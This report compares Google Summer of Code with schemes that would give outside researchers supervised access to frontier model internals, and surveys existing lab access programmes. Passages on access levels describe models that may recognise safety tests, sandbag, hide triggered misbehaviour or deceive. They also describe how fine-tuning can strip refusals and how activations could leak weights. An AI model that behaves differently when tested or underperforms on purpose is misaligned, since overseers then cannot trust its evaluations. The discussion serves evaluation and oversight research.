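# The Google Summer of Code as a model for supervised outside access to frontier AI models

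## The Summer of Code and the question of outside access to frontier models

Google Summer of Code (GSoC) is a yearly online programme in which Google pays newcomers to write open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Each newcomer completes one project for an established open-source community, and a mentor, an experienced developer from that community, guides and grades the work. The first season ran in 2005. By the start of the 2026 season, the programme had brought in more than 22,000 people from 123 countries (Google, 2026).

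Outside researchers want to study the inside of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, and the companies that develop them have reasons to refuse. Any scheme of supervised access would have to settle whom to admit, who supervises the work, and when it has gone well enough to continue. GSoC has settled similar questions every year for two decades, so its design is a natural one to examine and try in this harder case.

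### Origins and purpose

Byfield reported in *Google's Summer of Code concludes* (September 2005) that the idea came from Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page. Chris DiBona, then the company's open source programme manager, told Byfield that the founders wanted students "exposed to real developers". DiBona himself hoped to bring new contributors into long-established projects. The name alludes to San Francisco's Summer of Love in 1967.

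Google planned 200 places but doubled the number after a notice on the technology site Slashdot drew a surge of interest. DiBona's *Supporting open source* (2005) reports that Google and 40 partner groups chose 400 students from 49 countries out of 8,744 applicants. Each student was due $4,500 and the host community received $500 per student, so the season's grants came to about $2 million.

The first season had administrative problems. Jane Weidman, who coordinated it for the Linux distribution Ubuntu, told Byfield that mentors could not talk to applicants before choosing among them, so applicants with better English were sometimes chosen over better programmers. Students complained of lost paperwork, slow payment and a 30% American tax deduction that many of those abroad had not expected. DiBona thought a second season was likely but did not promise one. The restriction on contact no longer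 applies, and Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* now tells applicants that earlier interaction with the mentor is the most critical factor in a good proposal.

Google says the programme's goal is to bring newcomers into open-source communities for the long term. *Start Your Open Source Journey*, Google's leaflet for the 2026 season, lists four aims, all of which concern the newcomers rather than the software: their first step into open source, their staying on, their skills and their exposure to professional practice. Newcomers receive the stipend if their mentor passes the work, even if the organisation doesn't use the code. Google also denies that GSoC is a recruiting scheme, although DiBona said in 2005 that the company "gets to see up and coming developers at work".

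The main product of a GSoC summer is a contributor who may stay in open source. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study written partly by Google's GSoC staff, describes the programme as a cycle in which some newcomers later return as mentors. Outside research on an AI model would put findings ahead of retention, so a safety researcher who spends three months studying a model from the inside and never returns may still have succeeded, provided the findings are sound.

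### Who does what

GSoC divides its work among three parties.

Google funds the programme, sets the calendar and picks the participating communities, which the programme calls organisations. Its administrators do not pick the newcomers' proposals, as Google explains in its guide for contributors. They can still check eligibility and remove anyone who breaks the rules.

Participating organisations choose the contributors and provide volunteer mentors from among their own members. To be admitted in 2026, an organisation needed at least 18 months of history, software already released under a recognised open-source licence, a list of project ideas and members willing to mentor. Google's 2025 programme rules also require each organisation to name at least two administrators, and allow it to accept or reject any proposal at its sole discretion.

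GSoC participants, called contributors since the programme opened to non-students in 2022, write the code. They must be at least 18 and either students or beginners in open source. Someone who has submitted a few small fixes still counts as a beginner, but someone who contributes regularly to a project does not. Despite the 2022 change, 89% of the contributors accepted in 2025 were enrolled in an academic programme, according to Google. Contributors receive a stipend but work as independent developers, not as employees of Google or the organisation, and must publish their finished code under an open licence.

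Google funds the Summer of Code projects, but the participating organisations choose them and the people who work on them. Neither side has to trust the other completely, because Google can drop an organisation that neglects its duties, and an organisation can reject any proposal it dislikes.

### One season, from idea to grade

According to Google's timeline, organisations applied between 19 January and 3 February 2026, and Google published the list of those accepted on 19 February. Applicants then had about a month to read the project ideas and talk to the people behind them. *GSoC 2026 selected projects* (2026), published by the Rust Project, which develops the Rust programming language, reports that the project's members discussed ideas with applicants in a public chat and that some applicants contributed substantial code before the programme formally began. Proposals were due by 31 March,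 and the Rust Project received 96, 50% more than the year before. Organisations ranked their proposals by 21 April, and Google announced the accepted projects on 30 April. Contributors spent most of May learning about the code and the community, and began coding on 25 May. In early July mentors passed or failed them in a midterm evaluation, and Google paid the first part of the stipend to those who passed. Contributors on the standard 12-week schedule submitted their work in the second half of August, and mentors then had a week to submit the final evaluation, on which the second payment depended. Longer projects could run until 2 November.

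Projects come in three sizes, of roughly 90, 175 and 350 hours. The largest is about nine weeks of full-time work, spread over a summer.

### How many people get in

Google's *The Journey Begins* (2026) reports that 15,245 applicants sent 23,371 proposals for the season and that 184 organisations took on 1,141 contributors. The organisations had more than 2,000 mentors and organisation administrators in total. Stephanie (2026), in a message to the programme's discussion group on the same day, *GSoC 2026 Contributors announced*, gave the totals as 1,142 contributors and 183 organisations.

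The programme accepted 1,141 of 15,245 applicants, or 7.5%, about one in thirteen. Applicants submitted 23,371 proposals, so the acceptance rate per proposal was 4.9%, about one in twenty. The rates differ because a person may submit up to three proposals but can win only one slot, which is a funded place for one project. A newcomer can use the per-applicant rate to judge the odds of acceptance, while the per-proposal rate is closer to what the organisations experience, since somebody has to read each proposal.

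The table compares 2026 with the previous two seasons. The 2025 figures are those Taylor, Radomile and Ortiz (2025) announced in *GSoC 2025*. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who sent a proposal | 6,518 | 15,240 | 15,245 |
| Proposals | 9,107 | 23,559 | 23,371 |
| Contributors accepted | 1,220 | 1,272 | 1,141 |
| Organisations | 195 | 185 | 184 |
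| Mentors and administrators | over 2,800 | over 2,350 | over 2,000 |
| Accepted, per applicant | 18.7% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Accepted, per proposal | 13.4% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of applicants more than doubled while the number of places barely changed. From 2024 to 2026, the pool of mentors and administrators shrank by more than a quarter, and the number of proposals per mentor or administrator rose from about three to nearly twelve.

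Much of the increase in proposals took applicants very little effort, so the falling acceptance rate doesn't show that the programme has become more than twice as selective. In May 2026, the Eclipse Foundation's *GSoC next steps* passed on guidance to mentors in which the programme's organisers described "a surge in AI-generated pull requests and proposals" (a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code) and widespread burnout among the volunteers. They judged the current mechanics "not sustainable" and expected community building in 2027 to look quite different. Xing and colleagues, who read the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, found that proposals had become weaker evidence of an applicant's ability and that one organisation had left the programme because the work exceeded its capacity. An access programme modelled on GSoC would therefore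 adopt a design that has a long record but that its own organisers now want to change.

### What lies inside a model

An outside researcher would ask to see the internals of a large language model. The model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and ends with a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The internals are the three kinds of number that matter in this process.

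The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and they stay the same from one question to the next unless someone trains the model further. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The activations are the values the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they differ with every input. The gradients measure how much a slight change to each weight would change an output.

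A single unit with invented numbers shows all three. Suppose it receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If a unit has weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 and receives inputs 3 and 4, its output, or activation, is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If the inputs change to 1 and 1, the activation becomes 1, although the weights stay the same. With the original inputs, the gradient for w₁ is 3, because raising w₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output from 2 to 2.3, three times as much. The gradient for w₂ is 4. A real model connects a vast number of these units and applies nonlinear functions between layers, but the terms mean the same thing. Developers train a model by computing the gradients of its error and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

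Weights are more dangerous to hand over than activations or gradients. Someone with a full copy of the weights, a description of how they fit together, and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge and train its safeguards away. A single batch of activations or gradients is only a partial record of how the model processed certain inputs, although someone who collected many batches might learn a good deal from them.

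### Why researchers want to look, and why labs keep the models closed

Much research doesn't require access to a model's internals. Shevlane's essay *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, written when GPT-3 was the leading example of such models, cites studies of GPT-3's truthfulness and biases by researchers who could only submit text and read the reply. Such studies establish how a model behaves on the inputs someone thought to try.

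Researchers who can only read a model's replies have more trouble establishing why it behaves as it does than what it does. Two models may give the same honest answer, one because honesty has become a general habit and the other because the question resembles those on which training rewarded honest answers. Their answers will match until they are given an unfamiliar question. A researcher with access to activations can look for an internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones and check whether it holds up on new material. A researcher who can also alter the activations can test whether the pattern causes the answer or merely accompanies it. Gradients help to find which of the model's billions of weights most influenced a given output. These methods may not work, since a pattern that looks like honesty may track something else, but researchers cannot try them with replies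 alone.

Shevlane makes two claims in support of letting outsiders do this work. The first is that no company can understand and fix the safety problems of very large models alone, whereas academics are well placed to study how models work even though they cannot afford to build them. The second is that a company cannot convince others on its own that its model deserves trust. A company could partly address the first problem by hiring more researchers, but this would not solve the second, because the people who need convincing have no reason to take an employee's verdict on the employer's product as final.

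There are also reasons to keep models closed. Large models with many uses can be used for harm, and a developer who publishes the weights can no longer see or stop what people do with them. Labs also want to keep a commercial advantage. Theft threatens both safety and that advantage, since a thief who gets the weights acquires dangerous capabilities and an expensive asset. Shevlane also raises the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time a technology's effects become clear, it may be too late to reverse them. A lab can withdraw access to a model only while it has not released copies that it cannot recall.

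Shevlane's remedy was structured access, which lets people use or study a model through a controlled interface without receiving the model itself. This leaves open how much of a model's internals a lab can expose before an attacker could use that access to steal the model. It also leaves open who should choose the researchers, set the terms of their access and supervise them, and a programme like GSoC might help answer these questions.

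### The question, and what it assumes about people

The question is which parts of the GSoC design could govern supervised access to model internals, and what would have to be true of the participants for each part to work. The parts are the published project ideas, the ranking of proposals, the capped number of slots, the personal mentor and the pass-or-fail evaluations. The comparison is analytical, as a search found no earlier proposal to run model access this way.

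Some of the roles are easy to match. The outside researcher corresponds to the contributor, the supervisor, normally a lab employee, to the mentor, and the finished study to the finished code. Google's role is harder to match. In GSoC, Google pays the contributors and administers the program but does not own the projects, whereas a lab that ran its own scheme would own the model, employ the supervisors, choose the researchers and perhaps pay them. Shevlane suggested that labs might delegate decisions about permitted uses of a model to "a trusted and neutral third party". Such a body could in principle serve as administrator, though it would still depend on the lab for the model and for most of the people who understand it.

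GSoC's assumptions about participants are easy to overlook because they rarely cause trouble there. A contributor has almost nothing confidential to take, since the organisation's code is already public and the contributor's own code must become public. A failed project typically wastes some money and a volunteer's evenings. Under Google's rules, a participant who undermines the programme can be removed, lose the stipend and possibly be banned from later programmes, but these penalties deter only someone who wants the stipend and plans to return.

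An honest and competent outside researcher would fit that picture fairly well, and the open issues would be whether the scheme picks worthwhile studies and whether supervisors have time for them. A careless researcher might leak something accidentally. Someone who joined to steal the weights would lose little by forfeiting the stipend, so a design that works for honest, competent researchers may give no protection against theft.

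Lab supervisors would also differ from GSoC mentors in their expertise and interests. GSoC admits students and beginners, so the mentor generally knows the project far better than the contributor does. An outside researcher may know more than the supervisor about the method in use, and the supervisor would then be approving steps that only the researcher could easily check. A GSoC mentor also has every reason to want the contributor's project to succeed, whereas a lab employee supervising a study of whether the lab's model is safe may be helping to produce a result that the employer would prefer not to see published.

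## Kinds of access to a model, and what AI labs grant today

A GSoC slot gives a contributor a project, a mentor, a stipend and a deadline. It doesn't have to include permission to see the code, which is public. In a scheme for model access, a slot would consist mostly of permissions, and "access to the internals" is too vague to define one. For example, permission to read a model's activations doesn't necessarily include permission to change them, and researchers can train a model further without seeing its weights.

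### What a researcher can do with a model

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts the ways of working with a language model into five categories: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying and "meta". Each can help a researcher find out, for example, whether a model that behaves well in safety tests does so because it recognises the tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was concerned that such recognition might explain the low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

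Sampling means sending the model prompts and collecting its replies, usually through an API, a connection that lets the researcher's program call the lab's. The researcher can set the same task twice, once in the form of a test and once as ordinary work, and compare the model's behaviour over thousands of runs. Sampling may also include a view of the scores behind each reply. At every step the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit. A sampling algorithm turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The usual rule is

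pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If there were only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token would have a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. A researcher who cannot change the temperature may therefore miss replies that the model gives often at another setting.

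Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. To check whether a model is hiding a skill during tests, a researcher can train it briefly on correct solutions and see whether its score rises more than such brief training could explain. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher only supplies examples. Some studies also need reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for certain outputs, or control over the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

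Inspecting a model means looking at its weights, activations or gradients, or at the information that passes between its layers. With this access, the researcher could train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations alone whether the model is being tested.

A researcher can test whether a pattern found by a probe affects the model's behaviour by modifying the model's internals while it runs. In an ablation, the researcher sets part of the network to zero, or to its average value, and watches what changes. If the model starts to misbehave when the researcher suppresses the "this is a test" pattern, the pattern was helping to produce the good behaviour. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can run an ablation without knowing the original values, and can train a probe without seeing the exact activations. A lab could therefore allow computations on its model's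 internals without letting anyone copy them.

The meta category covers materials and facts about the model, such as its training data and architecture, snapshots from different stages of training, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. With snapshots, the researcher could find out when in training the model began to recognise tests. Without basic facts about a model, researchers can explain its behaviour wrongly. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had never had such training.

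### How much access different research needs

Bucknall and Trager examined what kinds of model access researchers had used in 66 AI safety papers they collected in April 2023. Of 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built. Only one of 18 academic papers did so, and most of the others used open models or a commercial API. The search started from the publications of five AI companies and added papers that cited them, so it probably exaggerates the companies' share of the field. It is less likely to have created the difference between company and academic papers.

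Interviews with 12 researchers supported this. Seven of them, all based mainly in universities, said they often chose projects according to the access they had. One wanted to study how models handle variables, for example after a user says that *x* will stand for a certain word. The large commercial models did this easily, but the open ones did it poorly, so there was little to investigate in them. Open models have since improved greatly, but the same problem arises whenever a behaviour appears first in closed models.

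Fields of research differ in the access they need. Most evaluation work, which measures what a model can do and how safely it behaves, needed only sampling, sometimes after fine-tuning. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers, which tried to make models more honest or helpful, used fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, needed both inspection and modification, and one interviewee said it would need "everything".

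Bucknall and Trager nevertheless recommended that labs offer a research API that did not let researchers inspect or modify internals. They considered the internals too sensitive and the methods too immature. The concern about methods has weakened since 2023, as Charnock and colleagues cite several studies in which work on the internals of open models uncovered harmful behaviour that sampling had missed. The concern about sensitivity has not weakened, and a scheme that offers access to internals has to address it.

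Their research API would instead offer logits, fine-tuning, model families, better information about each model, and continued access to old versions. Continued access matters because if a lab retires a model halfway through a study, the researcher can't finish the experiments or let anyone else repeat them.

### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues wrote about a narrower activity, testing models for dangerous capabilities such as skill in cyberattacks. They treat model access, information about the model, and time as separate things that a lab can grant.

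They grade model access by depth, so their categories don't correspond one-to-one with Bucknall and Trager's. Black-box access lets the evaluator query the model and read its outputs. It can include more than a paying customer gets, such as the reasoning the model writes before its answer, the ability to turn safety filters on or off, or a "helpful-only" version that isn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds the probabilities of output tokens, a partial view of the model's internals, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator view and change all activations and gradients, and choose the loss function for fine-tuning. The weights can still stay on the lab's servers.

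A lab can give outsiders information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the lab's own tests and the safety measures. Each of these four types has a minimal, a substantial and a comprehensive level. For the lab's own tests, a minimal disclosure is an assurance about the results, a substantial one describes the method and sample size, and a comprehensive one includes full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, a minimal disclosure, stating that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

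The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under EU law, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. For one person working eight-hour days, 20 business days is 160 hours, slightly less than a medium GSoC project of 175 hours. A week is 40 hours, less than half of the smallest GSoC project. Evaluators work in teams, so their total effort is larger, but adding people cannot fully make up for having less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

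A lab cannot always make up for a shortage of hours, permissions or documents by granting more of the others. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be very hard to find by sampling, even for someone who has the full training data. Many internal reports are of little use to someone who has only five days to read them. A slot for model research would therefore have to specify all three, whereas GSoC sizes its projects in hours alone.

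### What each level can reveal, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues combine the three elements into Access Levels 1 to 3 (AL1 to AL3). They match these levels to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The match is their interpretation, and they warn that it is based on what labs have made public.

AL1 combines black-box access with mostly minimal information and at least 20 business days. An evaluator can find obvious weaknesses and estimate how much the safeguards achieve by comparing the model with and without them. Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a model gave a dangerous reply once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who sampled 1,000 replies would still have a 37% chance of seeing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and would need about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments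 large enough for statistical significance could get expensive.

The main danger at AL1 is that a dishonest evaluator could misuse the model, since a helpful-only version would help with a cyberattack as readily as with a test. Competitors can also train a cheaper model to imitate the original's outputs.

At AL2 the evaluator also gets token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning, the responses of the safety filters, and more detail about the lab's tests. If the dangerous reply in the illustration depends on a single token, the evaluator can read its probability of 0.001 from one query. For a longer reply, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02 also give 0.001. This is the probability of only one wording, and a dangerous reply can have many. The method also requires the lab to show enough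 of the token probabilities. In August 2023 OpenAI's API gave probabilities for no more than the five most likely tokens, which would usually have excluded a token this rare.

Those same probabilities can reveal part of the model's design. A language model computes its long list of token scores from a much smaller set of internal values, and someone who collects enough of these lists can work out how many internal values there are. Records of successful fine-tuning attacks or gaps in the filters could also help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier labs, with ordinary technical and legal safeguards. Labs have already granted parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of how they worked.

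AL2 would not be enough for most interpretability research. Charnock and colleagues list some activations under grey-box access but omit them from their specification of AL2, and they include full access to activations only at AL3. An outside researcher who wants to train a probe on a frontier model would therefore need AL3, the top level.

AL3 adds white-box access, comprehensive information and more than 20 business days. Evaluators could look for internal signs of lying or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), and could change activations to bring out hidden behaviour. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from open models. The methods should carry over to closed models, which are networks of the same general kind, but nobody had publicly shown how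 well they work at frontier scale under a lab's restrictions.

AL3 also carries the greatest risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues write that activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct parts of a model or even its weights. Bucknall and Trager state more firmly that a person with comprehensive access to activations could infer the weights approximately "without significant difficulty". The risk depends heavily on how comprehensive the access is. Unlimited raw activations from every layer carry far more information than the accuracy score of one probe, and a slot could allow access to the score without the activations.

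### Studying a model and using one

A lab that gives academics free use of its best model widens access, but may do nothing to help researchers study the model itself. A biologist who uses a model to design experiments wants a capable, affordable assistant that seldom refuses legitimate requests. If the lab replaces the model with a better one, the biologist benefits, but a researcher studying the old model may have to start again because it is no longer available.

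Labs worry mostly about harmful output, such as working attack code, when someone uses a model, but letting someone study the internals also raises the risk of the model being stolen or of people learning how to defeat its safeguards. Some research involves both use and study, as when an evaluator removes a model's safeguards to find out how much it could help a hacker. Most schemes have one clearly dominant purpose, and a lab can be generous with one kind of access while offering almost none of the other.

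GSoC slots resemble access for studying a model, because a contributor works on the software itself. A program that gave out free subscriptions would need to check eligibility, but it would have little use for mentors or a midterm evaluation.

### An illustrative ladder

Bucknall and Trager proposed "differentiated access", in which a lab gives shallow access to many researchers and more sensitive access to those it has more reason to trust. Each researcher would get only the minimum access the project requires. They suggested that a board independent of the company's own research could decide case by case, but left open how it should draw the lines between tiers.

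Under staged access, a single project would move through those tiers in steps. The steps below illustrate this for the study of test recognition. No lab uses them, and the working days are invented.

| Stage | Permission | Work in the example | Condition for going on | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None at the lab; the researcher works on an open model | Write and test the code for the probe and the ablation | The code runs, and the question needs the closed model | 10 |
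| 2 | Sample a fixed version of the lab's model and see token probabilities | Compare behaviour in tests and in ordinary work | The comparison is sound, and outputs alone can't settle the question | 10 |
| 3 | Run approved computations on activations and receive summary results | Train the probe and learn its accuracy | The supervisor can reproduce the result on new material | 10 |
| 4 | Change activations during a run and receive the outputs | Suppress the pattern and watch for worse behaviour | The researcher shows why summaries are not enough | 10 |
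| 5 | View selected raw activations and gradients on the lab's systems | Trace how the pattern forms | The project ends | 20 |

The stages take 60 working days, or 12 weeks, the same as the standard GSoC schedule and three times the minimum in the EU code. The researcher does not receive the weights at any stage.

Most projects should not reach the top stage of the ladder. A study of how often a model refuses harmless questions, for example, could finish at stage 2 and be a complete success. The ladder differs from GSoC, where passing the midterm evaluation gives contributors no access to code they could not already see. On the ladder, a favourable judgement also gives the researcher new access that could be misused, so a supervisor's mistake would do more harm.

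Under the condition in the table, researchers can move on to stage 3 if their comparison of the model's test behaviour with its ordinary behaviour was sound and there is a good reason to look inside the model. They don't need to have found a difference, because that requirement would give every researcher a reason to find one.

Fine-tuning does not fit neatly on this ladder. It can remove a model's refusals, which makes misuse easier, but it may reveal less about the model's internals than raw activations do. A summary from a probe may reveal more about the internals while doing little to make misuse easier. A single ladder works only if the risks of misuse and theft rise together, so a working scheme would probably need to handle fine-tuning separately.

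Timing also limits access. A lab may still be changing a model in the weeks before its release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that even a 20-day evaluation can test a different version from the one the public gets. A 12-week project would suit a model that the lab has already released and will keep available.

### Credits and subscriptions

The schemes open to the most people offer the most limited access. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers at universities, other research organisations and non-profits can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits to study responsible deployment, risks and social effects. The credits last 12 months and work only with publicly available models. OpenAI particularly encourages early-stage researchers and those with little money to apply.

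The company reviews applications every three months for relevance and signs of fraud, and sends credits to successful applicants about four to six weeks after the review. Someone who applies just after a review could wait more than four months, whereas GSoC applicants in 2026 heard back a month after the deadline. The terms don't include a supervisor or a final assessment. Researchers who want more credits must apply again and can describe their progress so far, which is the closest equivalent to GSoC's midterm evaluation.

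Recipients of API credits also remain under OpenAI's normal usage policies. If safety research leads to a warning or suspension, the researcher can appeal through the help centre. Unlike a GSoC contributor, who can turn to a mentor who knows the project, the researcher has no mentor to explain that a batch of alarming prompts was part of an experiment.

OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* offers scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of models including the GPT-5.6 family. It starts with 10,000 places and is due to reach 100,000 through 2027. The initial 10,000 is nearly nine times the number of contributors that GSoC accepted in 2026. Supervising these places takes little effort because the programme exists to speed up the researchers' own work, from grant applications to testing hypotheses.

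Anthropic divides its API credits similarly. Its AI for Science programme gives free credits to scientific projects, with an emphasis on biology, and applicants describe their team and project on a form. Its arrangements for researchers studying its models have been less formal. The May 2024 version of Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* asked alignment researchers to email their affiliation, previous work and two or three sentences about their plan. By June 2025 Anthropic also had an External Researcher Access Program, which invited researchers from all disciplines to buy API credits for their studies.

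### Fellows who work with a lab's staff

The Anthropic Fellows Program looks much more like GSoC. Fellows spend four months on a safety research question with a mentor from the company and aim to produce something public, such as a paper. Mentors pitch ideas, much as GSoC organisations list ideas for contributors to start from. Fellows choose among these ideas and shape the project with the mentor. Applicants do not need a doctorate or earlier publications.

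Anthropic's fellowship programme began with plans for 10 to 15 fellows for six months. Anthropic now reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025, of whom over 65% have published work from their fellowship. That rate is encouraging, but there is no comparison group, and the company selected people it expected to do good research. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 over four months. This is sixty times OpenAI's maximum research credit, not counting the mentor's time.

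Fellows have done interpretability research, including an open-source method for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an output. Anthropic's published terms do not promise them access to the internals of its own model, Claude, and fellows could do much of this work on open models. A lab may give an occasional collaborator employee-level access, but none of these programmes offers it as standard, even to people who work closely with staff, and outsiders have no public way to apply for it.

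The fellows also have limited independence. They work on Anthropic's research priorities with Anthropic's mentors, and over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time. This arrangement may suit research that helps a lab make its models safer, but it is weaker for checking the lab's statements about them, because a fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to avoid conclusions the lab would not welcome.

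### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators come closer to the checking role, and some see a model before its release. They do not apply through an open call. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developer can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

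Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff, in proportion to the purpose of the audit. They define four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator receives. An auditor at the lowest assurance level relies heavily on information from the company, while one at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

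On the other scale, evaluators mostly get black-box access and sometimes parts of AL2. Charnock and colleagues found earlier cases of labs letting outsiders fine-tune a model, adjust its sampling or view token probabilities. They found no company that had given evaluators more than the code's 20 business days. Evaluators have the expertise and purpose to justify deep access, but short deadlines and private contracts limit what they can do.

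### Vetted access for cybersecurity

Labs have built their most developed system of access tiers for security work, where defenders and attackers use the same skills. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, which dates from the time of the GPT-5.3-Codex model, addressed the problem that automated monitors for suspicious activity also hindered legitimate security staff. Trusted users could do more security work, and teams that needed still more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

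In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without the system-level filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to do security work and to refuse less often.

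In the company's own test on requests involving advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0% of the time. Removing Sol's outer filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model's training still led it to refuse. The tiers' names give little idea of these differences, so anyone designing stages of research access would need to measure what each stage lets people do.

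OpenAI controls entry through identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal declarations, and it requires individual users to have hardware security keys from 1 September 2026. It also limits requests to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, but a team applies for the tier its work requires, and OpenAI does not describe Red as a reward for good work under Blue. Daybreak therefore has no mechanism like the ladder's for judging one stage before opening the next.

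Daybreak is also a scheme for using models rather than studying their internals. A participant may find hundreds of flaws in other people's software without learning anything about the activations of GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI gave some trusted customers early access to that model, and the published result was praise for how it sped up their security work. The vetting and the experience of running it at scale do carry over to research on internals.

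### When access stops

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, days before expanding Daybreak, OpenAI had delayed a forthcoming model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, an unsigned news summary, cites researchers as saying that Trusted Access for Cyber had revoked their limited access that month. This unconfirmed report is weak evidence that the revocation happened and no sound basis for guessing why. OpenAI's 10 August announcement about Daybreak does not mention any withdrawal of access.

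There is better evidence of access ending for reasons unrelated to the users' conduct. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of their release to comply with a US government directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reported that Fable had by then been unavailable for two weeks, and that OpenAI was restricting the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

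A GSoC contributor who loses a mentor still has the code and can finish the work or hand it to someone else, but a researcher whose access to a closed model ends in week six may have nothing left to work on. A slot would therefore need terms for interruption, such as extra time or a right to publish partial results. No lab could promise that a government would never intervene. Nationality could also become a condition of entry, which would make the scheme less international than GSoC.

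The table compares the main schemes with GSoC. "None known" means that the published terms and accounts of the scheme mention no such feature.

| Scheme | Open call | Supervisor | Cap | Completion test | Stages | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSoC | Yes, yearly | Yes, a mentor | Yes, 1,141 contributors in 2026 | Yes, midterm and final | None that widen access | Not applicable; the code is public |
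| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Yes, quarterly review | None known | $1,000 per grant; no known limit on places | None known | None known | No |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Yes | None known | 10,000 places, rising to 100,000 | None known | None known | No |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | Yes | None known | None known | None known | None known | No |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Yes, rolling | Yes, a mentor | Selected cohorts; current size not published | None known; the aim is a public output | None known | Not promised |
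| Outside evaluation before release | No, private contracts | Varies by contract | Chosen by the lab | None known | None known | Occasional partial access; no white-box trial known by January 2026 |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Yes, with vetting | None known; OpenAI monitors use | None known | None known | Two tiers, but no known progression | No |

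## How proposals are ranked and slots are divided

In GSoC, the organisations decide which proposals they want and in what order, and Google decides how many each organisation gets.

### From proposal to accepted project

An applicant can send up to three proposals, to one organisation or several, and may propose a project that is not on an organisation's list of ideas. Once applications close, each organisation's mentors and administrators read its proposals. Google's *Project Selection* tells them never to accept an applicant based on a proposal alone, and to have at least one conversation with the applicant first.

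The organisation then ranks the proposals it wants, with its first choice at number 1. It can rank a proposal only if at least one mentor has committed to the project. It should not rank two proposals for the same idea, because two newcomers could then spend the summer competing to do the same job. If ten people write excellent proposals for one idea, nine are left off the list before Google considers it.

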